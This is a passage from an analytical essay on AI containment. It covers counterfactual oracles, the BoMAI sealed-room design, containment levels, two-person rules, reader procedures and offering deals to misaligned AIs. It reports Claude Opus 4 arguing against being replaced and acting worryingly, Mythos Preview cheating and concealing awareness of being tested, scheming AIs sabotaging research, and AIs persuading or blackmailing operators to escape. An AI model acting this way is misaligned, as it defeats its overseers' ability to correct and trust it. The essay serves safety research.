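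A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure affects a question about events N days ahead. This breaks the chain but still allows a single step back. The pauses could be long. An organisation that asks 20 week-ahead questions a day, with a separate 1 per cent draw for each, would have an erasure after about five days on average and then stop for seven. With one draw for each day's batch, it would stop for about seven days in every 107.

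### Boxed Myopic AI

The counterfactual oracle is unsuitable for questions whose answers only a person can grade, such as whether a research plan is promising. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a system for such questions, called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. It holds a conversation with an operator, who reads its text on a screen and replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. "Myopic" means that the AI's reward is episodic, with each conversation as one episode.

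In Cohen and colleagues' design, the operator is sealed in a room with the computer for the whole episode. If he presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns a reward of zero. The AI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after he leaves, and by then it has already received all the reward it is built to maximize. A plan to gain power outside the room therefore cannot increase its reward. The operator is there so that the AI can work on tasks that no program can score, not as a safety measure.

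The room has to block every signal the operator could send, because the AI may have persuaded him to send one. In the proposed design, he sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a metal cage that stops radio signals. He types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either gap rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this.

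An AI with no wish to leave still needs a strong box, because the box is the reason it lacks that wish. If the operator could send a message during the episode, an accomplice outside might be able to increase the reward before the episode ended, and influence over the outside world would become useful to the AI again.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The AI also has to believe that outside events cannot increase its reward, but it doesn't know this at the start. It learns by weighing many possible models of how its actions lead to rewards, and at the start of each episode it plans with the most probable one. Two models may fit all its experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. An AI that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting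 a process after he left that would change the stored number.

Cohen and colleagues penalise memory to favour the first kind of model. A model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the memory the model uses to predict what happens during an episode. If β is one half, ten extra cells of memory reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that follows outside events as they happen.

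The safety theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- The true model of the environment is among those the AI considers, and so is the true behaviour of a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions while it learns.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. A benign model is one whose rewards do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in the same episode caused.

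The proof also takes for granted that nobody has tampered with the computer. It concludes that

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every model the AI plans with is benign) = 1.

The operators can therefore make eventual safety as likely as they want by choosing a severe enough penalty. The paper also proves that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while consulting the mentor less and less.

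Neither result establishes when the AI becomes safe. A more severe penalty also reduces the starting weight of the true model, and the paper's bound on how much the AI consults its mentor is inversely proportional to that weight. For the period before the AI becomes safe, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This is plausible for an AI that starts out ignorant, but a current language model is trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before it is confined.

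There is little evidence for the memory assumption. Cohen and colleagues compared the number of variables in ten simulated control tasks with the width of the neural networks in programs that succeeded at them. The widths ranged from 8 to 128 for tasks with up to eight variables, and from 400 to 1,600 for the two tasks with 24. They say this shows only that the assumption is testable. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it.

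### The operator in the room

BoMAI still has a strong motive to influence one person, the operator, because he types in its reward. A correct solution earns reward only to the extent that he can recognise it as correct, and a convincing false solution earns just as much. BoMAI also has reason to persuade him not to leave early, because it earns nothing for the steps that remain once the door opens.

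Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI may deceive the operator, but do not consider this dangerous because people can discover the error and try again. If a convincing plan turns out to be faulty, operators could ask in the next episode for the best argument that a new plan will fail, and so become better judges. This works for mistakes that show up in time and do limited damage. Although BoMAI has no reason to put a harmful step into a plan, it also has no reason to leave out one that the operator will not notice, and that step becomes dangerous when the operator carries the plan out of the room and people act on it.

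The paper treats blackmail as more serious. The AI might threaten damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards. The paper's reply is that the AI can act outside only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. It also expresses doubt that a threat of worldwide catastrophe would be the AI's most credible option. The first reply is sound if the operator does nothing, but then he also discards the work he went in for. To use any of it, he has to be sure which parts are harmless, but the paper says that he might act as the AI's agent without knowing it.

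*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version of the work, sketches two variants meant to make answers correct as well as convincing. In one, two AIs share the room and argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and the operator decides who wins. Both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend against an able opponent.

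In the other variant, the operator gives the AI no reward. At the end of an episode he reads a description of a possible event and states how likely he thinks it is. The AI's score, which it tries to maximize, is the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual outcome. If he says 80 per cent, the score is about −0.22 if the event occurs and −1.61 if it doesn't. The AI therefore does best by making him a better forecaster. To stop it from arranging events to match his forecast, Cohen and colleagues have it predict the outcomes as if its own actions could not affect them. They still want the sealed room, because outside it the AI would have a reason to seize power and replace the operator with somebody who forecasts better. This variant addresses deception more directly than the debate does, but it covers only knowledge that improves forecasts of events whose outcomes people can later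 verify.

### Whether training produces such an AI

As with the low-bandwidth oracle, the safety of both designs depends on the AI pursuing only the reward its designers wrote down, but training may produce an AI with other aims. The entrant who proposed the smaller questions conceded that the scheme offered no guarantee against this. In the same discussion, a commenter asked for arguments that training will find a model with the desired property, rather than arguments about what a reward-seeking model would do.

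Even a small stray motive could change the counterfactual oracle's forecast. In the share example, forecasting 40 loses the oracle 3,600 points, but only in the 1 per cent of cases when nobody reads the answer, so the expected loss is 36 points. The panic happens in the other 99 per cent. An oracle that valued causing the panic at just 37 points, about a hundredth of the score at stake, would forecast 40. Hiding half the answers would raise the threshold to 3,600 points, but operators would lose the use of those answers. A low rate of hiding therefore makes the oracle more useful but leaves less margin for an error in its motives.

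BoMAI avoids the problem in theory because its algorithm calculates the action with the highest expected reward and has no other aim. But nobody could run that algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and hope that designers of practical systems can adopt its features after a proper analysis. If a system were trained to approximate the algorithm, operators would again be unsure of its motives.

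None of these papers tests a language model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle was a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and Cohen and colleagues did not build BoMAI. The counterfactual oracle would be much easier to test than BoMAI, since it already suits forecasting questions with numerical answers. A good result would show that the model forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but would be little evidence of what it would write if it ever had a reason to persuade its reader.

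One contest commenter remarked that counterfactual oracles resemble supervised learning, in which a system learns to match answers that already exist. Language models begin in much this way, by predicting text that people have already written and that the predictions cannot change. Developers then commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards whatever makes a good impression on a reader. An organisation can adopt part of the idea without either design by not training a confined AI on readers' reactions to its messages. A model that has already learned to please its readers may continue to do so, but it will not learn from their replies which arguments work on them.

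## The case for conversation with separated roles

To learn what a confined AI can do, or is inclined to do, researchers have to give it tasks and read what it writes. They may also need to ask why it took an odd step and follow up on its answer. Supporters of conversation with separated roles accept that this exposes the reader to the AI's influence, and they guard against it by keeping the power to act away from anyone who talks to the AI.

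Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, regard a container as a temporary tool for testing an AI while developers try to give it more lasting safety properties, such as a willingness to let people correct its faults. A container that prevented the tests would defeat that purpose. Babcock and colleagues also worry that researchers will work around a safeguard that gets in their way, and break something critical to security in the process. A moderate rule may therefore protect an organisation better than a strict one that staff evade.

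*The AGI Containment Problem* points out that the tests that would show whether an AI is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. For example, an organisation cannot know how persuasive its AI is until somebody has read what it writes. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 forum post from a training programme for alignment researchers, suggests a partial solution. Operators begin with automated tests that report a single percentage, and move on to tests that expose people to more information only if the AI passes. If it fails at any stage, they retrain or shelve it. This gives them some evidence before the first conversation, although an AI that recognises the early tests could pass them by hiding what it can do.

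### Levels of containment

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy sort containment measures into light, medium and heavy. Their 2016 paper defines the levels by how much they burden the developers, and the 2017 guidelines add most of the examples.

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About that of adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
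| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | No build-up of knowledge about researchers between runs; outside supervision tested by drills; special hardware |
| Heavy | A severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few shuffled yes/no answers; running the AI under encryption; a very inaccessible data centre |

The guidelines also require developers who use heavy containment to have strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligence could not get around it. Costly containment is not always strong. Cutting a computer off from every network imposes significant costs, according to *The AGI Containment Problem*, but does little to protect the test results or the hardware from the AI.

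Babcock and colleagues expect that in a competitive field, any developer who uses heavy measures will fall behind. They think responsible researchers who know that their AI may be near human level would probably accept medium measures. Most practices that protect a conversation are medium measures, since they take extra staff and time but leave the AI able to work.

The 2016 paper argues that operators should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI past some level of intelligence, and that past a higher level they should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. Unlike a conversation, a log gives the AI no feedback, but it may still contain text that the AI wrote for whoever opens the file.

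The paper gives no figure for either threshold. As evidence that the first one exists, it cites the AI-box experiment, in which some gatekeepers released the person playing the AI even though they had money at stake. Supporters of conversation therefore agree with the minimal view about sufficiently capable systems. The two sides disagree about whether a particular AI is that capable, and there is no accepted way to find out.

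### Choosing and protecting the readers

Security training usually has to prevent mistakes by laypeople or by staff spread across a large company. Only a few people need to talk to a confined AI, so an organisation can screen and train them carefully. Babcock and colleagues think this makes the problem easier, but add that those people could face extremely clever trickery.

Screening for good character is not enough. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered even an oracle potentially dangerous, and an AI that can offer people almost anything can tempt generous readers too. Babcock and colleagues also mention that stress from the high stakes may lead staff to make mistakes, and that an employee may deliberately release the AI for ideological reasons. Screening would therefore have to cover a reader's circumstances and convictions as well. For example,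 a parent with a seriously ill child is more easily tempted by an offer of a cure, however honest they are.

The AI also needs to know something about its readers to exploit a weakness. The guidelines classify personal information about researchers as sensitive, along with books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship. Developers of current language models can still withhold facts about particular people, but it is mostly too late to withhold the books because the training data includes a great deal of such material.

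The medium measure against this is to prevent the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Besides the resets described earlier, this requires operators to keep old transcripts out of its input. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge a conflict with research on teaching an AI what people value, which requires information about people's preferences. The same information would help an AI manipulate them.

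The guidelines also propose that a supervisor watch the conversation in real time, without taking part, and be able to stop it. Drills would test this supervision. In a drill, a colleague might secretly play the AI and try to talk a reader into breaking a rule, while the organisation checks whether the supervisor steps in. The guidelines call for varied drills, presumably because staff who have rehearsed only one kind of attack may learn to recognise a drill.

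Babcock and colleagues suggest that a system for detecting escape attempts may need to censor the details of what happened. If alerts quoted the AI, it could set off the alarm on purpose to reach everyone on the alert list. A censored alert might contain only the time, the channel and the length of the message. Recipients would then have less information for judging how urgent the alert is, which may make it easier to ignore.

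Some people near the system, such as electricians and cleaners, have had no training, and the action that frees an AI may look harmless to them. Babcock and colleagues give the example of plugging something in, and want organisations to identify such actions and warn the people nearby. A specific warning, such as "Do not connect any device in this room, whatever you read on a screen or a printed page", is easier to follow than a general statement that the AI may be manipulative.

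### Limits on the length of a conversation

In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing search chatbot, which was not a confined AI, to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft also cleared the context at the end of each session. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), the change followed incidents in which researchers and journalists had got the chatbot to become "emotional" or reveal internal information.

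Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that it limited chats because very long ones could confuse the model. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing*, the company had found that sessions of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or drift from the intended tone. Microsoft did not present the limit as protection against persuasion. The limit had little effect on most users, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Researchers who study a confined AI may need long conversations much more often.

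A session limit mainly restricts feedback. In five turns, the AI sees only four responses to its own words before it loses everything it has learned about the reader. The limit does little to restrict the amount of information the AI can send, because five replies of 300 words hold about 9,000 bits, five times as much as the persuasive letter in the earlier calculation. The reader also remembers earlier sessions, so an argument can still build up over ten sessions in a day. A reader can even undo the reset by pasting a summary of the last session into the next one.

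### The two-person rule

The armed forces have long guarded against a single person's error or betrayal. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) says the two-person rule for nuclear weapons is meant to ensure that nobody acting alone can perform an incorrect or unauthorised act on a weapon. Commanders mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability check and completed the training. They must also understand the task well enough to notice a wrong step promptly, and they have a duty to stop it.

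Several details of the instruction would suit a confined AI. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they do not tamper with it. By that standard, an operator alone at a console with the power to release the AI has already broken the rule. The people who control entry to a zone may not team up with those inside it, which suggests that a gatekeeper should not also serve as the second reader. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, so a new reader would always work with an experienced one.

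In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within a short time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. This design is worth copying because it works even when staff are tired or no longer take the rule seriously. The software equivalent is a control that widens the AI's access only when two people enter separate credentials.

Separation of roles goes further, because it removes the power to act from the people present. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes devices that require a code before anyone can arm a warhead. For some systems, staff store critical parts separately until they receive an authorised order. Two crew members who agreed to misuse such a weapon would still lack the code or a critical part. Similarly, two readers who both wanted to release an AI would lack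 the credentials to do it.

The military also separates knowledge from access. A U.S. Department of Defense directive bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is a category of secret information about how somebody might defeat a weapon's safeguards. An organisation following this example would not let the engineers who know the container's unrepaired flaws talk to the AI, because it might get them to reveal those flaws.

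Adding people does not always help. A separate U.S. Air Force rule requires at least two people for any operation with a nuclear weapon, but also limits the total to the minimum the work needs.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious limit. The two-person rule works best when an error or bad intention arises in one person and leaves the other unaffected, but an AI, unlike a warhead, can make the same argument to both readers. A weapons technician can also check a colleague's actions against a written procedure, whereas no checklist reliably shows a reader that a colleague has come to believe something false.

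### Negotiators, prison officers and astronomers

In police crisis negotiation, a negotiator commonly talks to the hostage-taker while a commander who stays out of the conversation decides what to concede and whether to send officers in. The negotiator can truthfully say that somebody else must approve a demand, which buys time and gives the hostage-taker less reason to press for an immediate yes. A reader with no power to release the AI is in a similar position. However, delay also tires a hostage-taker and may calm them down, whereas an AI does not tire, so delay helps only the people dealing with it.

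Prison officers are often trained to handle a slower kind of pressure. A prisoner may ask an officer for a small favour that breaks a minor rule, then use the officer's fear of being found out to obtain a larger one. The usual defence is to report the first favour before it becomes a secret. People who read a confined AI's messages would likewise report every small departure from procedure, without fear of punishment. Experiments would need to test whether such training protects people against an AI.

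Astronomers have a formal rule about replying to unknown senders. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) replaces the 2010 version. Under its seventh principle, nobody should reply to a confirmed signal until international consultations, through the United Nations and other representative bodies, have considered whether to answer and what to say. The declaration leaves the procedures for those consultations to a separate agreement. The SETI Institute (2026) confirmed that the update keeps the no-reply policy.

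The rule takes the decision to reply away from the people who receive the message, who may be excited and in a hurry. It does not restrict reading, and discoverers should promptly publish a confirmed detection and any information they have extracted from the signal. This makes more sense for a distant civilisation than for a confined AI, because an exchange with another star takes years and the sender cannot watch its readers react, while an AI can revise its approach within seconds of a reply.

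Publication could still be dangerous if the message itself did harm. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can be certain of making a complex alien message safe. People could study a simple image on paper, but a longer message might need a computer to decompress or display it, and the instructions for doing so would be code from an unknown source. Even TeX, a system for typesetting equations, is a full programming language, so a file of mathematics could contain a virus.

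Quarantining the computer is not enough if the message contains an AI. Hippke and Learned imagine running the AI in a box on the moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The experiment is pointless unless people talk to the AI, and it might offer them a cure for cancer in exchange for 10 per cent more computing capacity. Accepting would begin a trade with no clear limit, even though it seems rational. Staff would also go home with their own feelings about the AI, and a leak could start a public movement for its release.

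Hippke and Learned conclude that if the chance of escape is above zero in every period, the AI will eventually get out. This follows only if the chance does not keep shrinking and the experiment never ends. An organisation that runs a confined AI for a week and then shuts it down does not face certain escape. Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" people to read an alien message, because they believe the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. They offer no calculation for either judgement.

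Operators can display a confined AI's messages as plain text, without links, attachments or anything that runs when someone opens the message. This removes most technical attacks, but the organisation still needs its other rules to deal with persuasive ones.

### One message from arrival to reply

The following sequence combines these proposals and practices. None of the sources sets it out, and its times and numbers are illustrative. Suppose a confined AI is working on a week-long programming test. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, it sends an unsolicited message to its console. It writes that a fault in the test software is corrupting the results and that it could repair the fault if it had access to one more folder. It adds that a researcher's work will be wasted unless somebody acts by morning.

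The system saves the message in a log that the AI cannot alter and sends a censored alert to the person on call. That person can pause the test or shut the AI down but cannot widen its access.

In the morning, two readers open the message separately, as plain text. Neither has credentials for the folder. Before they discuss the message, each fills in a form with four fields: the kind of request, the kind of claim behind it, any offer or threat, and any deadline. Both record a request for wider access, a claim about a fault in the test, no offer or threat, and a deadline within a day. If each field has four possible entries, the form carries at most eight bits, so the readers pass on almost none of the AI's wording. If the two forms differ, an outside supervisor investigates why.

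A 24-hour delay then applies to any decision that would give the AI more access. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* lists time delays among the promising safeguards, along with collective decisions and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity. People are more likely to judge well when they have time to think, and a fixed delay means the AI gains nothing by setting a deadline. Staff may restrict the AI at any time, because an emergency can justify reducing its access but never expanding it.

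During the delay, an engineer who has not seen the message runs a standard check of the test software and finds that the software has damaged some results. Meanwhile, a reader picks one of four replies that the organisation wrote in advance. The reply confirms that the message arrived and that the organisation will decide by Thursday. The reader adds no names, thanks or questions. The choice among four replies gives the AI at most two bits of information, and the system sends every reply at a fixed hour so that the timing reveals nothing. The AI does not learn who read its message or whether its argument affected the reader.

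On Wednesday, two people with authority over the AI's access receive the forms and the engineer's finding. They have not read the original message. They could refuse the request, open the folder or ask staff to repair the fault, and they choose the repair. This deals with the real problem without giving the AI anything it asked for. The AI learns of the decision through a second scripted reply.

The engineer's check contributes more to safety than either form does, because it tests the AI's claim without exposing the engineer to the AI's argument. But a true claim may still be part of a plan, since the AI could have caused the fault to have a good reason for asking. The check also helps little when people cannot test the claim, as with a prediction about a rival laboratory.

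The procedure is slow, and a test might lose more than a day over a fault that takes ten minutes to fix. If messages about such faults arrive every night, staff will want to shorten the delay. The form also has no place for a problem that nobody foresaw. Suppose the AI reports that the test data contains real people's medical records. The organisation needs to know this, but a field for "other matters" would let readers pass on free text, including the kind of argument the form was meant to block. The organisation could send such cases to a separate panel that reads the original message and has no say over access.

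The sequence assumes the message arrives at the console. If it reaches somebody's private email, as in the Mythos Preview test, the recipient should forward it to the readers without replying.

### What a second reader adds

Suppose that a certain kind of message persuades one reader in ten. If two readers respond independently, the chance that it persuades both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. The second reader has reduced the danger by a factor of ten.

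Readers are unlikely to be fully independent, because some arguments work on almost everyone. Suppose 5 per cent of the AI's arguments persuade every reader, and that one reader's overall rate is still 10 per cent. The other 95 per cent of arguments must then persuade each reader with a probability *q* that satisfies

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10,

so *q* is about 0.053. If readers respond independently to these other arguments, the chance that both are persuaded is

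0.05 + 0.95*q*² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3 per cent. The second reader has cut the danger roughly in half, and a third would barely change it.

| Number of readers | All persuaded, independent readers | All persuaded, 5% of arguments work on everyone | At least one persuaded, independent readers | At least one persuaded, 5% of arguments work on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
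| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

The last two columns matter when one persuaded person can do damage alone. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* warns that every additional person who looks at a superintelligent AI's output adds a point of failure. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested its language model LaMDA and became convinced that it was "a sweet kid". He made confidential information public, invited a lawyer to represent the model and took his concerns about Google to a member of a congressional committee. Google eventually dismissed him. He didn't need a colleague's agreement for any of this, and the model probably had no plan to influence him.

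Extra readers therefore help with decisions that require everyone's agreement, but they make it more likely that someone will leak information or act alone. The post's rule of thumb for a sufficiently capable model is to remove a researcher at the margin unless the information that person gains is valuable enough. This fits the Air Force's practice of requiring two people while keeping the total number of people low.

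An organisation can try to make its readers more independent by having them read separately, as in the sequence above, and by choosing them from different professions. An argument that appeals to a programmer's pride may not persuade a lawyer. This reduces the number of arguments that work on everyone, but it cannot remove weaknesses that most people share, such as sympathy for somebody in pain.

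The calculation also treats the AI's arguments as a random sample, but a hostile AI would choose them. If it could recognise the 5 per cent that work on everyone, it would use only those, and both readers would fail every time. Scripted replies and resets matter even with two readers because they keep the AI from learning how readers respond, which makes those arguments harder to pick out.

Role-play could help to estimate how much readers' weaknesses overlap. The 2022 post proposes a contest in which a person playing the researcher earns points for correct answers to scientific questions and loses many more if the "AI", played by a team of persuasion experts, escapes. An organisation could run the game with one reader and then with two, and check whether both give in closer to 1 per cent or 5 per cent of the time. A good result against human experts would still be little evidence of how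 readers would fare against an AI that is better at persuasion.

Separating the people who read the AI's messages from the person who makes the decision reduces the need for independent readers, because the AI's wording can't directly affect a decision-maker who never sees it. The organisation still has to stop a persuaded reader from repeating the AI's argument to the decision-maker in casual conversation.

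## The case for answering the AI in good faith

The safeguards described so far treat a message from a confined AI mainly as a possible attack. Some researchers think this leaves operators unprepared for a message that deserves a hearing. The AI may have found a dangerous fault or have a sound objection to its task. It may be suffering, if it is capable of that, or offering to cooperate on terms the operators would gladly accept. These researchers want the AI to have a recognised way to be heard and operators to reply truthfully. They don't ask operators to do whatever the AI requests or to tell it everything they know.

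### A permitted way to object

An AI that can object openly has less reason to go around its operators. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) provides some evidence for this from fictional tests. When Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced, it argued for its continued existence. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to behaviour that worried Anthropic when the scenario left it no other option. The company concluded that it should change how it retires models, as well as train them to view retirement more calmly.

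These tests suggest that a model with no outlet is more likely to misbehave, but they don't show how much an outlet would help. An AI could object, be refused and then bypass its operators anyway.

An outlet for the AI may also give operators early warning of technical problems. In tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that internal activity associated with desperation built up as the model repeatedly failed a task, then dropped when it cheated. An operator who knew the model was stuck might have been able to step in before it cheated.

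Anthropic already trains its models to object in approved ways. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, says Claude should express disagreement through avenues that the people responsible for it would endorse, and should not act alone. For example, if Claude found evidence during a task that its client was committing a massive fraud, it should normally raise concerns or decline to continue. Anthropic reasons that Claude may lack context, cannot always check what it sees, and may be the target of a deception designed to provoke it. Claude should also object before it starts if it can, since leaving a task half-finished may do more harm than finishing it or never starting it.

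This advice works only if somebody receives the objection. If the only channel out of a sandbox is a field for test results, an AI that follows the advice can refuse the task but cannot explain why. Its operators may then record the refusal as a malfunction.

### Why trade might be better than conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue on strategic grounds for dealing honestly with AIs. The owner of a misaligned AGI, one that pursues goals people do not want, has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it, which gives the AI good reason to resist. Threats of punishment do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

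Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are illustrative, and each pair lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

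Each side gains one point by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

Promising to treat the AI well, for example by giving it a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, may not remove the incentive to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that such promises are roughly zero-sum, and that people cannot credibly commit to keeping them as AI improves. Suppose peace is worth 3 points to each side, and a promise moves 1.5 of the humans' points to the AI. Peace is then worth 4.5 to the AI, so it no longer gains by attacking peaceful humans. But peace is worth only 1.5 to the humans, who now gain 2.5 by attacking.

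Because trade can benefit both sides, Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. If continuing trade raises each side's payoff from peace by two points, to 5, peace is worth more to each than a successful attack, which is worth 4.

Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Trade therefore gives both sides a reason to cooperate, but they also need some basis for trust.

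A confined AI is in a much weaker position than the systems in this model, and no laboratory can grant it legal rights. Salib and Goldstein's examples also include people giving an AI computing power in return for a cancer cure, which is very close to the bargain that Hippke and Learned feared would have no clear limit. A written contract sets a limit only if the operators remain willing to refuse further contracts.

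### Deals with an AI that is unlikely to win

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris apply the idea to weaker systems in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A schemer is a misaligned AI that secretly works against its developers. An early schemer has at most about a 1 per cent chance of ever gaining significant control of the future, and it should expect a more capable successor to replace it. If the successor is likely to have different goals, the early schemer may prefer a modest payment from people to a small chance of gaining power.

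In return for good-faith answers, a confined AI could show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws, such as a hole in its own sandbox.

The AI gains from a deal if

*q* × *v* > *w*,

where *q* is the probability that people will pay, *v* is the value of the payment to the AI, and *w* is the value of its best alternative. If *w* is 1 and the AI thinks payment is 50 per cent likely, the offer has to be worth more than 2. At 10 per cent it has to be worth more than 10. A reputation for honesty therefore makes deals cheaper. Raising the offer is a poor substitute, because an implausibly generous offer may itself look like a lie.

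AIs cannot enforce contracts in court, so Stastny and colleagues suggest that the developer donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The trustees would spend the money as the AI wished, as long as this was harmless. They would keep most of it invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Under this arrangement, the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company that confines it.

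A reward years away is worth little to an AI that cares mainly about the near future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that people can complete and verify soon. For example, operators could offer the AI an hour of supervised computing time for reporting a security flaw that an engineer can confirm the same day.

Even opening negotiations is riskier for the AI than for its operators, because the operators keep whatever the AI reveals, while the AI normally forgets the conversation. Stastny and colleagues think developers should regularly ask their AIs about deals and promise to compensate any AI that reveals its misalignment.

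Paying for confessions may produce false ones. Stastny and colleagues lean towards paying only AIs that really were scheming and could help. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence, since a bare admission would not convince sceptics. But even an unsupported claim of misalignment is informative, because an AI that makes one cannot be honest, aligned and well informed about its own goals all at once.

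None of this is likely to work on an AI that has a good chance of taking power. Stastny and colleagues expect such a system to ignore the offer unless people can promise it an enormous reward.

### Telling a promise from a test

A confined AI has good reason to doubt any offer it receives. Its operators control what it sees and remembers, and researchers routinely place models in invented situations. In Anthropic's automated safety tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6 per cent of the model's replies showed signs that it thought it was being tested, and in most of these cases the model did not say so. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was about 0.3 per cent.

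In one test, a simulated user who claimed to be a long-time meditator asked the model about its consciousness. The model answered as if the questions were sincere, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the exchange as a "sophisticated manipulation test". The tool can make mistakes, and this is only one conversation, but the suspicion was correct. The model might also suspect an operator who asked the same questions sincerely.

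In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that a developer choose a fixed piece of text, called an honesty string, and promise that everything it tells the AI alongside that string is true. Researchers could still lie to the AI in tests that don't include the string.

To see how this could help, suppose that only 1 per cent of the offers an AI might receive are sincere. Suppose also that the string accompanies every sincere offer and one false offer in 10,000. An AI that knows these rates can calculate the chance that an offer with the string is sincere:

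0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99.

If the string appears with 1 per cent of false offers, the chance falls to about 50 per cent. A few careless or dishonest uses can therefore destroy most of its value.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes how a company might protect such a signal. Only designated administrators could place a statement between two "honesty tags", and software would remove the tags from everybody else's input. The company would log every known use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The policy allows the tags to accompany false statements in two cases. They may do so in the text that a model first learns from, such as online discussions of the policy. Testers may also use false tagged statements on a model that has to withstand any possible input, but only after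 the company has trained that model not to trust the tags.

The AI still has to believe that the policy is real. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic method that would let a language model verify the sender without outside tools, and a developer could tamper with those tools. He and Forethought therefore want companies to make public commitments early, so that future models learn about them from public discussions that would be hard to fake. This might not convince a confined AI, because it cannot check whether its developer wrote those discussions too.

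A company also has to decide which lies it will stop telling. Finnveden would still allow fake opportunities to escape and misleading information about security, because neither resembles a negotiation. Operators could tell the AI that some of what it hears about these subjects is false, without saying which parts. By this standard, the escape test of Mythos Preview was acceptable, but a false offer of payment for a confession would not be.

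Finnveden applies the rule to past experiments. He objects to one in research on "sleeper agents" (models trained to hide harmful behaviour) because the researchers made the model an offer and did not follow through when it confessed. He approves more of a later experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, who offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main promises. Greenblatt's prompt still contained false statements about Anthropic's training. Finnveden would have told Claude that some of what it had heard might be inaccurate, but that these promises would be kept.

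The rule makes it harder to study how an AI responds to offers. Researchers would want to know this before they rely on a deal with it, and false offers are an easy way to find out. Finnveden accepts that developers may have to choose between a model they can test on every kind of input and one they can credibly negotiate with. They could keep a separate version for each purpose, but would then have to assume that the two behave alike.

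His other remedy is to compensate an AI that harms its own interests by helping people, especially if they deceived it. The developer would save the model and the relevant prompts so that later investigators could work out what it was owed. Researchers could still run the test, but the AI would have to trust people to compensate it, which might not happen for years.

### What Anthropic offers its models

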